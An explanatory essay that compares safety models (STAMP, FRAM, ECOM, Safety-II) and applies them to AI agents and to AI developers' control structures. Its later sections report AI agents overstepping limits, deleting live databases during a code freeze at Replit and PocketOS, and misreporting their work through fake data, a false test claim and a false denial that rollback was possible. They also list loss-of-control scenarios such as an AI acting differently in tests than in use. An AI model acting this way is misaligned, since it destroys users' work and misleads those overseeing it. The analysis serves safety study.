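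| Aspect | Meaning | For "give the drug" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What activates the function | The pharmacy delivers the drug |
| Output | Its result | The patient has had the drug |
| Precondition | What must be true first | Someone has checked for allergies |
| Resource | What the function needs or consumes | A syringe and a free nurse |
| Control | What supervises or regulates it | The prescription |
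| Time | Timing that affects it | At least 30 minutes before surgery |

Two functions are coupled when the output of one becomes, for example, the input or a precondition of the other. The analyst identifies the functions, estimates how much each one's output varies in timing or precision, works out how the variations combine through the couplings, and looks for ways to manage the combined variation. The full diagram shows all the couplings that could occur, while an instantiation shows those that occur in one scenario.

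Suppose a patient needs a drug before surgery at 12.00. The hospital's rules allow the doctor to prescribe it as late as 10.30, the pharmacy to take 45 minutes and the nurse to take 30. The surgeons may start up to 15 minutes early if the operating theatre is free. On a normal day the patient gets the drug at about 10.55. One day everyone uses their full allowance, so the nurse gives the drug at 11.45, just as the surgeons begin, and it has no time to work even though everyone followed the rules.

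Hollnagel calls the general effect functional resonance. When variations in two or more functions coincide, they may dampen or amplify each other, and the outcome can be out of proportion to any one of them. In the hospital the delays only add up, but they would amplify each other if waiting nurses rang the pharmacy and each call delayed the next delivery.

The claim that harm can come from ordinary variation with nothing violated is true here only of the departments' own rules, because the hospital did violate the system's constraint that the drug must have 30 minutes to work. No department was responsible for enforcing that constraint, and STAMP is largely a response to accidents in which every part works as intended, so the example does not refute STAMP. In practice, FRAM and STPA differ in where the analysis starts. An analyst using FRAM begins with how people usually work and may discover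 that the surgeons' habit of starting early affects how late the pharmacy can safely be. An STPA analyst writes "drug given too late" almost at once, but still has to discover the habit when looking for causes.

Leveson objects that FRAM produces only a specification, which is a diagram of functions and their connections, and says she has never seen a method for analysing one. Going through every possible state would be impractical for a realistic system. For example, her group's specification of TCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance system, had at least 10⁴⁰ states. She also denies that resonance is a general explanation of accidents, because some involve no adjustments, such as when a tank corrodes until it bursts or a driver is daydreaming when the car in front stops.

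Leveson's counterexamples are convincing against FRAM as a theory of all accidents. The objection that FRAM offers no analysis is too strong, because estimating and combining the variations is an analysis, though it relies on the analyst's judgement. Adriaensen and colleagues also cite quantitative extensions of the method. Leveson complains that Hollnagel's two books on Safety-II never use functional resonance to explain an accident. She deliberately considered only those books, so her complaint applies more to them than to FRAM, which other researchers have applied to real work.

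### The Safety-II argument and Leveson's replies

*Safety II professionals*, by Provan, Woods and colleagues, distinguishes managing safety through centralised control from managing it through guided adaptability. Hollnagel calls the first Safety-I. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) defines Safety-I as having as few things as possible go wrong, and Safety-II as having as many as possible go right, with people seen as a resource rather than a liability.

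The Safety-II argument against constraining what people do has four steps:

1. Designers cannot specify work in full detail, because conditions change and time, information and materials are short.
2. People therefore keep adjusting what they do, and their adjustments are approximate.
3. The same adjustments explain why work usually succeeds and why it occasionally fails.
4. Constraining the adjustments to prevent failures would therefore prevent successes too.

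Hollnagel concludes that safety managers should study everyday work, dampen variation that is leading towards bad outcomes and amplify variation that is leading towards good ones.

Leveson accepts that people must adjust, and says that engineers keep people in automated systems for this reason. She doubts that people will usually know what to expect and be able to compensate. A pilot whose engines have all failed may understand the situation but be able to do little about it.

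Leveson rejects Hollnagel's claim that success and failure have the same explanation. She argues that her car's brakes stop the car because their performance did *not* vary, and that if two cases end differently, something in them must have differed. Hollnagel's claim is more plausible if it means that the same kind of behaviour produces both outcomes, and Leveson allows that he may mean only this. In the hospital example, starting surgery early saves time on most days and harms a patient on one.

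On this weaker reading, the last step does not follow. The hospital could require surgeons to check when the patient had the drug, which would prevent the harmful early starts and allow the rest. Leveson's similar example is a prescribing system that asks doctors to confirm what looks like a lethal dose. Some constraints do have drawbacks. Locked cockpit doors keep attackers out, but they also let a Germanwings co-pilot shut out his captain and fly into a mountain. Leveson thinks the lock is still right, because attackers are the more likely danger, and notes that crews now have override codes. Whether a constraint prevents too many successes therefore depends on the constraint.

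Leveson also asks how anyone would know in time which variation to dampen. A monitor can be wrong, as in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and in Warsaw, where an Airbus's software kept the pilots from using reverse thrust after landing. These are good examples, but they also count against constraints, because the software in Warsaw, like the Tupolev's automation in Moscow, was enforcing a sensible constraint with a false process model. A machine needs as accurate a picture of the situation to enforce constraints as it does to monitor variation.

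Hollnagel and Leveson also disagree about how much one can learn from success. Leveson points out that accidents are rare, so a dangerous practice may go well a hundred times before the conditions for an accident arise. Hospitals used the Therac-25 radiation machine hundreds of times before it massively overdosed a patient.

One of Leveson's own cases gives some support to the other side. A nurse did not give a patient a drug that was needed before a new type of operation. She had never given the drug for similar operations, no harm had resulted, and nobody had told her that this one was different. The handover between doctor and nurse did not cover the drug, the electronic record did not show who was responsible for it, and everyone thought someone else was giving it. The hospital had the problem analysed with Leveson's methods after it happened for the third time.

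The investigators in this case explained the nurse's omission by finding out what nurses usually did, although Leveson writes that she cannot imagine why accident investigators would spend time on how things usually go right. A study of ordinary handovers might have revealed the gap before anyone came to harm, provided someone also knew that the new operation required the drug. A hazard analysis should identify that kind of fact.

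Leveson calls Safety-I a straw man and Safety-II a "giant step backward". She says that engineers in aerospace and defence have worked to anticipate hazards for some 70 years, and that purely reactive safety work hardly exists, except perhaps in workplace safety. The Safety-II criticism of centralised control does not fully apply to STAMP, because a constraint such as "keep 30 minutes between the drug and the surgery" rules out one result and leaves people free to arrange their work in any other way.

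The remaining dispute is over how far to rely on people's ability to adapt. *Safe by design* (2020), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity by someone who attended a STAMP workshop at MIT, describes Leveson as believing that relying on human adaptation is itself dangerous, whereas resilience engineers think it inevitable in messy, complex systems. By this account, she holds that the design should contain the controls, so accidents are always the result of design errors. Leveson takes a milder position in her papers, where she expects operators to depart from unsafe procedures and objects to relying on people to adapt when the design gives them no means to.

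Neither side has tested its claim against the other's in a way that would settle the disagreement. Leveson cites the large fall in aviation accidents, but airlines and regulators changed aircraft, procedures, training and incident reporting over the same decades. They also trained pilots to make good decisions when procedures do not work, which is close to the Safety-II recommendations.

### Three methods on one robot

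Adriaensen and colleagues applied STAMP, FRAM and EAST (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork) to the same collaborative robot (cobot), a lifting arm on a mobile base. During drilling, the arm carries the drill over the operator's head while the operator stands with their back to the robot and guides the drill by two handles.

The base drives by itself between jobs, stays locked while the operator uses the arm to pick things up, and follows the operator sideways from one hole to the next during drilling. In the researchers' scenario, it follows only if the robot is in collaboration mode, the operator has both hands on the handles and the drill is active. A safety controller can stop the base.

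| Method | What the researchers drew | What they found | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP | Two control structures, one of the whole interface and one of the base | Gripping the handles also affects what the base does, which the operator may not realise | Unsafe control actions, which they covered in a separate STPA paper |
| FRAM | 23 functions in four clusters | Guiding the drill by hand is within two couplings of every other cluster | Most of the variation in the functions |
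| EAST | Linked networks of tasks, information, and people and machines | Managing the modes is the most connected task, with ten links | The interviews and observations that EAST normally uses |

They also followed the same disturbance through two of the models: dust from drilling, which can cover the safety sensor. In the STAMP diagram, the safety controller responds to the bad reading by stopping the base. In FRAM, the output of "sense obstacle" is an input to "lock" the base, so the disturbance can be traced from one function to the next. In EAST, the tasks of handling the arm received nine links, the most of any task, which could point to a place where a person gets too much information at once.

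All three analyses showed that managing the modes was central. Their agreement is weak evidence because the same researchers built all three models, working from a press release, a video and mode rules they wrote themselves. Analysts working separately on a real workplace might have agreed less. The network measures also contain an error. In one column, the task ranked third scores 0.236 and the task ranked first only 0.045, so at least one printed figure or rank must be wrong.

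The study shows that the methods lead to different ideas of being in control. With STAMP, Adriaensen and colleagues show which controller can command or stop which. With FRAM, they first have to establish how control is spread over the functions, and being in control then means keeping the variation in those functions useful. They recommend STAMP for early design, when engineers can still choose the controllers, and FRAM and EAST for systems already in use, where people may have developed connections that no designer planned. This recommendation fits what each method requires, although a study of an invented scenario could not test it.

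Researchers have since extended FRAM to show where operators can intervene in automated work. *The FRAM-IA to Understand and Assess Distributed Cognition and Control* (2025) applies the extension to a pilot who takes over when the autopilot is no longer safe to use, and to an operator who presses a robot's emergency stop.

None of these FRAM results is direct evidence for or against ECOM, although both come from Hollnagel. A FRAM diagram has no layers or control modes, and "control" is only one of the six aspects of a function. The function "guide the drill by hand" could belong to tracking or to regulating, and the diagram does not show which. To test ECOM on the cobot, an analyst would have to sort the activities by goal and duration, then observe whether operators who are concentrating on drilling a straight hole still keep track of what the base behind them is about to do.

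## Developers, companies and regulators above the operator

A lorry driver may hurry to meet a schedule set by a haulage firm. The firm may have set that schedule because a customer threatened to leave and the law on driving hours allowed it. An analyst using STAMP can include all of these influences, since Leveson's generic control structure runs from the physical process up to the legislature. ECOM treats the schedule as a goal on the driver's targeting layer and has no further layer for the people who set it.

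An analyst can apply ECOM above the operator by choosing a larger unit. Organisations count as cognitive systems, so the firm, its drivers and its lorries can form one joint cognitive system. Accepting a contract then counts as targeting, and a dispatcher who follows the lorries on a map is monitoring. This works as long as everyone in the unit pursues a goal that the analyst can name. It fails for the inspector who checks driving hours, because the law they enforce exists partly to keep the firm from reaching its goal in certain ways.

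Researchers in air traffic control have extended ECOM from one workplace to several that pass aircraft across sector boundaries. They drew on field studies, observations and earlier literature to describe the strategies that controllers need to keep control of their own actions, hand control over, coordinate with others, and recover when control breaks down. They treated loss of control as a failure to adapt these strategies, and intended the model for debriefing controllers after incidents and finding flaws in the design of the work. The controllers all want the aircraft to arrive safely, so the assumption of a shared goal still holds.

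### Loops of observing, controlling and learning

*Striving for safety* (Flach, Carroll and colleagues, 2015) puts three nested loops inside every part of Rasmussen's hierarchy, which runs from staff to government. A cleaner, a manager and a regulator each have all three.

In the innermost loop, a person compares what happens with what they expected, and a difference is a surprise, as when a driver feels the car slide more than usual. In the next loop, the person compares what happens with what they intended, and a difference is an error, such as drifting out of the lane. Through the slower outer loop, other levels supply goals, rules and experience, which change how the person reads the evidence and responds to it. After a winter on icy roads or a training course, for example, the same driver will respond to the same slide differently.

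One of the two cases is slipping in fast-food restaurants. Many chains require a floor cleaner with enzymes that work only in cold water. Researchers found such cleaners in 25 of 36 restaurants, and 62 per cent of the staff who used them reported mixing them with warm or hot water. Most people believe hot water cleans better. A manager's reminder that clean floors prevent falls could therefore lead a worker to use hotter water, which makes the floor more slippery.

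Nobody in a single restaurant could easily discover this. Staff have about 4.1 falls per 100 full-time workers over two years, so a restaurant with 25 such workers has about one fall in that time, and it is easy to blame one fall on a careless colleague. A chain of 1,000 such restaurants has about 1,000 falls. The researchers came across the hot water by accident while studying slip-resistant shoes. Flach and colleagues conclude that nobody at any level can see the complete state of the system. Only someone who collects data from many restaurants can see the pattern, but the person holding the bucket decides the temperature of the water. The researchers recommended installing a dispenser that supplies only cold water, which would remove that choice.

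By contrast, in the other case, the Millstone nuclear power station, the staff saw the problem first. Pressure to cut costs had led to growing maintenance backlogs, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was receiving about 50 allegations a year from employees. The commission became more active in 1996, partly because *Time* magazine was preparing a story. It put the plant on a watch list and required proof that all three reactors complied with their licences before they could restart.

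The owners hired a new head of nuclear operations, who fired two vice presidents and demoted a third. Some months later he disciplined the manager of the oversight department over problems that had existed for years. Many employees took this as an attack on independent oversight. Flach and colleagues use the episode to argue that almost every decision is also a message, and that leaders learn the state of the organisation partly from unexpected reactions to their decisions.

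They recommend matching authority to information. People with unique knowledge of a local situation should be able to act on it without waiting for permission, within goals set from above. Emergency services often work this way. First responders treat the injured, while a command centre sends ambulances and helicopters, using reports from the scene and information the responders lack, such as which hospitals have room. Afterwards the fire, police and medical services compare many emergencies and revise their training. Each outer loop is slower than the one inside it, but has sources of information besides the inner loop's reports.

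Slow loops also need smaller corrections. Suppose a plant normally has 500 maintenance jobs waiting and the number rises to 600. Each month a manager adjusts the number of shifts using figures that are two months old. If the manager always corrects the whole difference in the latest figures, the backlog is back at 500 in month three. The figures still show 600, so the manager keeps cutting the backlog, which falls to 300 in month five and then rises to 800 in month nine. A manager who corrects only a quarter of the difference each month is within 15 jobs of 500 by month six and stays there. Flach and colleagues therefore advise small policy changes at the top and quick responses at the bottom, with larger steps from the top in a crisis.

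Flach and colleagues say that their framework offers no prescriptions, and they advise against using it to build simulations of organisations. They chose both cases after the facts were known. The cases show that the loops can describe how an organisation loses track of danger, but they give no evidence that a manager who used the loops would have noticed the danger sooner.

### Safety management as a controlled process

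*Safety management* (Wahlström and Rollenhagen, 2014) applies control theory to the management of hazardous plants, drawing on experience at the Swedish energy company Vattenfall. Its four conditions for control match Leveson's, except that a preference relation replaces the goal. This relation ranks outcomes and takes into account the cost of achieving them. The paper divides system states into safe, unsafe and undecided. The undecided category, which STPA lacks, is useful for organisations, where people often cannot tell whether their current state is safe.

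Their main example is a small group that investigates incidents at a plant and recommends changes. Others have to control this group, which itself helps to control the plant. The table shows one loop from each of four ranks in their analysis. Each loop is meant to keep the one above it in working order.

| What the loop controls | Loop | Its goal |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | Safety management | Reach the agreed safety performance |
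| Safety management | Experience feedback | Analyse incidents and recommend changes |
| The experience feedback system | Event calibration | Separate important events from less important ones |
| Activities within that system | Assessment of skills | Close gaps in competence |

Wahlström and Rollenhagen then check whether audits and management reviews can control the group. Auditors use a very simple model of the group, since they mostly check whether it follows its instructions. Wahlström and Rollenhagen doubt that anyone can fully observe the group's values, motivation and competence, though senior managers can get closer than auditors. If the plant files the group's reports without acting on them, the group controls nothing. By the same test, they doubt that managers can control safety culture at all, because nobody has a good model of how it relates to risk.

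Regulatory oversight is another control loop, outside the direct control of the plant's management. The operator remains fully responsible for safety, and regulators commonly specify the conditions that must hold but let the operator choose how to meet them. These conditions are close to Leveson's idea of a constraint.

Wahlström and Rollenhagen also consider polycentric control, in which units at different levels have their own goals and controls. Each unit is then small enough for engineers to model and check but, as they acknowledge, nothing guarantees that the units will act for the good of the whole. Their argument is from experience and they have not tested it, but their four questions are a quick way to find a control loop that is documented but does not operate in practice.

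### Commands down, reports up

Lintern and Kugler, in *Management by Hierarchical Control versus Mindfulness*, object that Leveson's model of organisations is too formal and rational. In her model, instructions go down and reports come up, but they object that it leaves out how people notice things, interpret them and have doubts. They want to add mindfulness, a term they take from the organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe. It means staying alert to small changes, deferring to whoever has the expertise, and thinking constantly about how things could fail.

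One example is the 1996 merger of two American railways, Union Pacific and Southern Pacific. The downward channel worked in the sense that instructions arrived, but management imposed new procedures without understanding the details of the work. This disrupted operations and appears to have led to several accidents.

They also argue that finding a hazard does not tell anyone how to control it. Removing predators from a forest, for example, has little lasting effect on their numbers, and a lasting change requires changing the food and shelter of their prey. A hazard analysis also gives no protection against hazards that people know about and ignore.

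Part of Lintern and Kugler's criticism does not apply to STAMP. They describe Leveson as resolving hazards through procedures, but an interlock on a reactor's valves needs no procedure, nor would a tap that supplies only cold water. A constraint such as the hospital's 30 minutes between drug and surgery also leaves open how it is met, which is the flexibility they recommend.

Millstone is a better case for the nested loops. Leveson's generic structure includes whistleblowers' accounts as feedback to regulators, and at Millstone the commission received such feedback about 50 times a year. An STPA analyst could ask why the commission did not act sooner, and might conclude that its officials mistook the complaints for ordinary grievances. That would be a false process model, so STAMP can represent the problem. But it explains little about how an organisation comes to hold such a belief, or what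 would make it reconsider.

Nested-loop models do better here, though not equally well. In COCOM, people's expectations direct what they look for, which explains why a manager might overlook a warning. But an analyst who uses ECOM to treat the whole plant as one joint system cannot represent distrust between its staff and its managers. Flach and colleagues give each group its own loops and its own way of weighing evidence, so the same disciplinary action can look like good management to one group and a threat to another. The point about predators applies to every model in this section. They all describe a controller that compares results with a goal, but none shows which actions will work.

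Mindfulness also has weaknesses. Lintern and Kugler admit they do not know what would make a complacent organisation change. An investigator can also blame almost any accident on a lack of mindfulness, since somebody nearly always missed a warning sign. A regulator can check whether a company has a channel for reporting incidents and how long it takes to respond to reports, but would struggle to check how zealously its managers reflect on failure. These weaknesses matter less because Lintern and Kugler propose mindfulness as an addition to hierarchical control.

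### Developer, deployer, user and regulator

Several parties stand above an AI agent, and each can see and change different things. The developer trains the model. The deployer, which may be the same company, uses it in a product or gives it to its own staff. The table shows what each party can usually see and change when the developer runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it, though contracts and laws change the details.

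| Party | Can change | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, built-in limits, which versions stay available | Its own tests, some of the traffic, customers' complaints | What the agent's work led to inside a customer's company |
| Deployer | The agent's tools, permissions and standing instructions, who reviews its work | Its own logs and incidents | How the developer trained the model, failures at other companies |
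| User | The task, approval of individual steps, when to stop | The agent's output and the steps on the screen | Settings behind the screen, other users' sessions |
| Regulator | Rules, reporting duties, penalties | What companies publish or report, and what investigations uncover | Daily behaviour |

If the developer instead publishes the model for anyone to download, it cannot withdraw the copies, and it learns about their use only from what others choose to report. The deployer then has to take over controls that the developer would otherwise have.

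In a STAMP control structure, the regulator is above both the developer and the deployer, and the user is above the agent. The relation between developer and deployer is harder to draw because neither commands the other, though a developer that runs the model can cut a customer off. Leveson's separate hierarchies for development and operations suit this case, with the developer in one and the deployer in the other. As with the pacemaker, an assumption made in one hierarchy may not reach the other. For example, a developer might test an agent on the assumption that a person reads every change it makes to a program. If the deployer lets changes go live unread, that assumption is false, and neither company may notice unless the developer wrote it down.

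The restaurant problem can recur here. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files once in every 50,000 tasks. A deployer that gives it 1,000 tasks a month will see this about once in four years, and will probably blame the person who wrote the request. A developer whose customers run ten million tasks a month has 200 cases a month, but can recognise them only if customers report them, since each deletion may look like a normal command in the traffic. A regulator could require these reports and compare developers, as aviation and nuclear authorities do with incidents.

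The parties also work at very different speeds. California's law SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds takes 8,640 steps in 24 hours. A regulator therefore cannot steer an agent by feedback. It has to rely mainly on feedforward, setting rules about what companies must have in place beforehand, and use incident reports to correct those rules.

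### Gaps in published safety frameworks

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* examines what AI developers have published about their own control structures. It uses STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a relative of STPA for systems that exist only as a general plan. An analyst takes a document describing how people intend to run a system and checks whether each control loop is complete, whether each safety responsibility belongs to someone, and whether the controllers are coordinated.

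AI developers do not publish such a document, so the researchers wrote one for an imaginary developer that uses an AI coding agent on its own software. They compiled it from laws and company publications, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If these sources did not specify something that the control structure needs, the researchers marked it as absent, unless it was a practice so common in the industry that its omission from the sources would not suggest absence. They then checked the resulting requirements against research, whistleblowers' accounts and investigative reporting, and marked each as supported, violated or unknown.

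The first pass produced 15 controllers, 21 control relationships and about 50 points where the published structure was incomplete or inconsistent. The sources describe in some detail how agents are monitored and restricted. The gaps there are mostly about quantities, such as whether a delay of about 30 minutes before a person reviews a flagged session is short enough for a fast agent. The sources contain much less about who sets policy and who coordinates.

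Four control actions have no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it every quarter
- pausing or restricting the model, or switching to a weaker and more trusted one
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

SB 53 requires the risk assessment and the incident reports, so an outsider might expect to be able to find out who handles them.

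The sources also do not specify who writes and updates the rules for the automated controls they describe, which include access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated security tests and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach). Suppose a company grants an agent one small exception to these rules each week, each for a good reason. Code reviewers look at individual changes, so after a year the agent has 52 exceptions and nobody has had the job of judging them together.

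The researchers also report that a named safety officer may authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but that no named counterpart may narrow the model's use. This asymmetry is somewhat overstated, because their table also lists safety officer decisions that "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. However, the sources do not name anyone who can pause or restrict a model already in use. The lack of a feedback channel in the table for either of the officer's decisions may be a more serious gap, because even an officer with full authority to restrict a model needs some way to learn when to do so.

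None of this shows that the gaps exist inside any company. A developer may have an experienced manager in charge of pausing models but not have published the fact. The researchers acknowledge this and treat each absence as something for developers to disclose or explain. Because they combined several companies' documents, the result does not describe any actual developer, and one company's documents may leave out more than the combined version does. Other analysts might draw the structure differently. The researchers also used a language model to help read the sources, with manual checks.

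The analysis does not extend beyond the developer. The regulator receives reports but is not one of the 15 controllers, and there is no outside deployer or customer. The researchers left out these higher levels to keep the system's boundary clear, although STAMP would let them be included. An analysis that included them could examine what a regulator would do with a quarterly summary, and how quickly.

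An analyst using ECOM on the same documents would probably not have found the missing owners, because monitoring an agent and deciding whether to pause it both have a place among ECOM's layers, whoever does them. The nested-loop view is more useful for asking whether people in the slower loops still have an accurate picture of the faster ones, which the published documents cannot show. To help answer this, the researchers recommend regularly reporting figures such as the time from an alert to an intervention and the number and age of exceptions. Because these figures could help an attacker, they suggest publishing only summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

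## AI agents as controllers and as things controlled

An AI agent that edits a program is both a controller and a controlled process, as is an airliner's brake computer. But the agent differs from a brake computer in ways that fit poorly with the assumptions of both models.

### A middle box or a partner

In a STAMP control structure, a coding agent is a box between the user and the user's files. The user sends it instructions and approvals and can stop it. The agent sends edits, commands and queries to the files and tools, reads the results, and sends messages back to the user. It is therefore both a controller and a controlled process. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) calls this a dual role.

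In STAMP, the possible arrangements of people and AI can be sorted into archetypes. In one, a person controls a process through an automated controller that may contain AI, drawn as a box between the person and the process. In another, an AI assists the person, and the two share one controller box. This shared box is the closest STAMP comes to a joint cognitive system, but the diagram does not show how the person and the AI divide the work.

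For Hollnagel and Woods, the user and the agent are partners in one system that keeps the software in a desired state. The agent does most of the work on the inner layers, such as changing a line, running a test and correcting the error. The user sets the goal, and the two share the monitoring. The agent might also qualify as a cognitive system by itself, because when it rewrites a function after a failed test, it changes its behaviour based on experience, at least until the session ends.

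Recent models of people and automation as joint systems come mostly from aviation and robotics. Lundberg and Johansson's Joint Control Framework can record an agent's perceptions, decisions and actions on the same score as the user's. The *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* comes closer to a coding agent, because its automation decides whether, when and how to inform the human. A coding agent does the same when it stops to ask a question or carries on. In the air traffic handover, however, designers settled in advance that the human would choose the solution and the automation would carry it out. A coding agent's share of the work can change with every request, as when a user asks it to explain one error and then to fix every error in the program.

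### The Replit deletion

The company Replit runs a platform that lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, a practice called vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app in July 2025. On 17 July, according to TechTarget, he posted that the agent had been covering up bugs all day with fake data and fake reports, and had lied about a unit test (an automatic check of one part of a program).

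The next day Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the entire database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, after over 100 hours of work in nine days. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change, and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. By SaaStr's account, the agent ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty.

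The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, was impossible. He tried the rollback anyway and reported that it worked, in a post that LatestLY reproduces.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data (the data of the live app). Fortune (2025) quotes him calling this "Unacceptable" and saying it "should never be possible". The agent's reasons are much less certain, because they come from messages it wrote when Lemkin questioned it. It wrote that it had panicked and had destroyed "months of work in seconds", although the project was nine days old. Some of the data may have been older than the app, but an analyst should not treat these messages as a record of what went on inside the agent.

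### An unenforced constraint with false feedback

An STPA analyst would start with the loss of the customer data. The hazard is that live data can change during a freeze, and the constraint is that nobody may change it. Lemkin had stated this constraint clearly, but only the agent could enforce it. SaaStr found that it could not enforce a true freeze on the platform. All eleven warnings went to the agent through the chat, and nothing blocked its access to the database.

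The agent's unsafe control action was sending a delete command to the live database during a freeze. Lemkin, the user, also committed one by not withdrawing the agent's access to live data when he declared the freeze. He could not easily have done so, because development and production shared a single database, and he did not know that they did. In its account, SaaStr partly accepts the blame ("Our fault?") and explains that the team never imagined that the two would be the same. As with the pacemaker that doctors fitted to children, a fact about the design had not reached the people who used it.

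The feedback was also false. Before the deletion, the fake test result hid the state of the program, and afterwards the false message about rollback nearly kept Lemkin from recovering his data. SaaStr attributes the rollback error partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback function that includes database changes, so the correct information existed. The indicator light similarly misled the Air Force operator about the relief valve, but Lemkin, unlike the operator, tried the backup.

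Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. Separation is close to what Leveson calls a passive control, because it protects the live data regardless of how the agent interprets its instructions. Replit's documentation now describes a separate production database for each published app. For some older databases, users have to switch this on when they publish, a control action they can omit. Publishing also applies changes to tables and columns, so an analyst should ask whether a table that an agent deletes in development will disappear from the live app at the next publication.

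The planning mode is a weaker control. SaaStr points out that it lets people talk to the agent during a freeze but does not seem to enforce the freeze. A user who needs one small repair has to leave the mode, and the freeze then depends on the agent again.

### A goal that never reached the inner layers

In ECOM, a freeze changes the goal on the targeting layer from building the app to leaving it as it is. On the monitoring layer, the new goal should have led to a plan to read and discuss only, and on the regulating layer, it should have ruled out any command that writes or deletes. The driver with a later appointment made this kind of change by leaving a longer gap behind the tractor. The agent's inner loops seem to have run as before, so it treated an empty query as an error to correct.

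The empty result should also have reached the outer control loops. The database held more than a thousand records, so the agent had reason to ask Lemkin what had happened. Instead the agent handled it at the regulating layer, as some of the weaker 747 crews acted on their engines without evaluating the result.

Using COCOM, an analyst might code the episode as scrambled control, since the agent seems to have pursued one goal and evaluated the outcome only crudely. The agent's message about panic also fits that mode. But scrambled control requires that the available time seem inadequate, and nothing in the accounts suggests a deadline. An analyst would do better to base the coding on the commands and disregard the word "panic".

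This reading also covers Lemkin's side of the work, because he belongs to the same joint system. On 17 July he had evidence that the agent's reports were unreliable, which could have led him to reconsider, on the targeting layer, whether to keep using it with real data. He worked over 100 hours in nine days, more than 11 hours a day, which left little time to reconsider. SaaStr later advised starting with minimal permissions and extending them as an agent proves reliable.

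The STAMP reading is more useful for preventing another deletion, because a separate database works even if the agent ignores every instruction. The ECOM reading better explains why eleven repetitions did not help, because a goal affects commands only once it has been turned into specific limits on them. That explanation is incomplete, though, because the agent's later messages acknowledged Lemkin's instructions, so it had received them. Neither model can determine whether the freeze played no part in the agent's choice of command or was outweighed by something else.

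### Prompts for finding causes

In the fourth step of STPA, the analyst works out why a control action might go wrong, and someone who knows aircraft but not language models may miss causes peculiar to AI. Barrett and colleagues wrote a table of prompts to help. They had noticed that researchers use "loss of control" for anything from a powerful system escaping from a laboratory to society slowly becoming more dependent on AI, and they wanted one structure for describing all of these.

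The table covers the simplest archetype, in which a human controller uses an actuator to act on a process that contains an AI, and a sensor to learn about that process. The controller might, for example, change the agent's standing instructions, add safeguards or shut the agent down. Barrett and colleagues go through each part of this loop and list how an AI could cause it to fail. The table gives some of their prompts, with the Replit case added where it fits.

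| Part of the loop | Prompt | In the Replit case |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's rules | The controller has no means of enforcing a control action | The freeze |
| Controller's rules | People depend on the AI too much to switch it off | |
| Process model | The controller thinks the AI is more capable than it is | Trusting its answer about rollback |
| Process model | The AI behaves well in tests and differently in use | |
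| Controlled process | The AI ranks its goals differently from the controller | Perhaps fixing the empty query |
| Sensor | The AI supplies inaccurate information | Fake data and reports |
| Actuator | The AI treats the real controller as an impostor | |

Each row of the full table runs from effect to cause: the hazard, the control action, the type of loss scenario, the causal factor, and the characteristic of AI behind it, such as agency or deception. Safety engineers can read the table in this direction. Barrett and colleagues also suggest reading it from cause to effect, so that people who write rules for AI can see what one characteristic might lead to.

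The prompts cover only AI-specific causes, so they omit the shared database. An analyst would have to find that with ordinary STPA. The hazard in every row is a placeholder, "System safety constraint X not met", so the table is useful only once the analyst knows what the constraint should be.

In their hypothetical example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read the chats of people it suspects of planning terrorism, and the agent flags any conversation that suggests a bomb threat. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified threat. Human controllers check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations and compare the flags with information from other sources. They can update the agent, add or exclude terms, or have more people screen the flagged conversations.

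In one of the resulting scenarios, a controller adds a keyword to the agent's instructions and the agent's overall accuracy falls, because nobody can predict how a new instruction will interact with what the model has learned. In another, the controller keeps using a faulty agent because the agency has come to depend on it.

Other parts of the case depart from the STPA handbook. For example, one unsafe control action is that the controller "believes the AI agent is safe" and puts it back into service. Leveson and Thomas keep beliefs out of this step because they are causes of unsafe control actions. The unsafe control action should be returning the agent to service while it still misses threats, with the false belief as one of several possible causes.

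Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their table is preliminary, covers only the operating phase, and leaves out management and regulators, several agents working together, AI that serves as the controller or assists it, and people who deliberately undermine control. They also say that they did not compare their approach with any other method, and they consider it an open question whether it can be used for AI far more capable than people. They report that the framework was straightforward to apply, but they applied it themselves to a case they had invented.

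Their archetype also puts the AI inside the controlled process, but the Replit agent was also a controller. The prompts help explain why Lemkin's control of the agent failed, but they do little to explain why the agent's control of the database failed.

### A process model that nobody can read

Engineers can read a brake computer's process model from its variables, but they cannot do this for a language model, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights and on the text it has received. No single variable records whether a freeze is in force. The analyst can still check what information the agent had, but not what process model it formed from that information.

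In April 2026, Raj reported in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds* on an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 met a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which destroyed the live database and its backups. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, the copy used for testing, and had not checked.

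The agent's explanation seems to describe a typical error in a process model, but it is a hypothesis. The agent wrote it after the deletion, in answer to a question, and a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what led to the command. An analyst can test the hypothesis by running the agent again in a copy of the situation. Suppose the agent deletes the volume in 9 of 20 runs, but in 1 of 20 when its instructions state that the volume holds live data. Then the missing information made the deletion much more likely, regardless of how the agent explained it.

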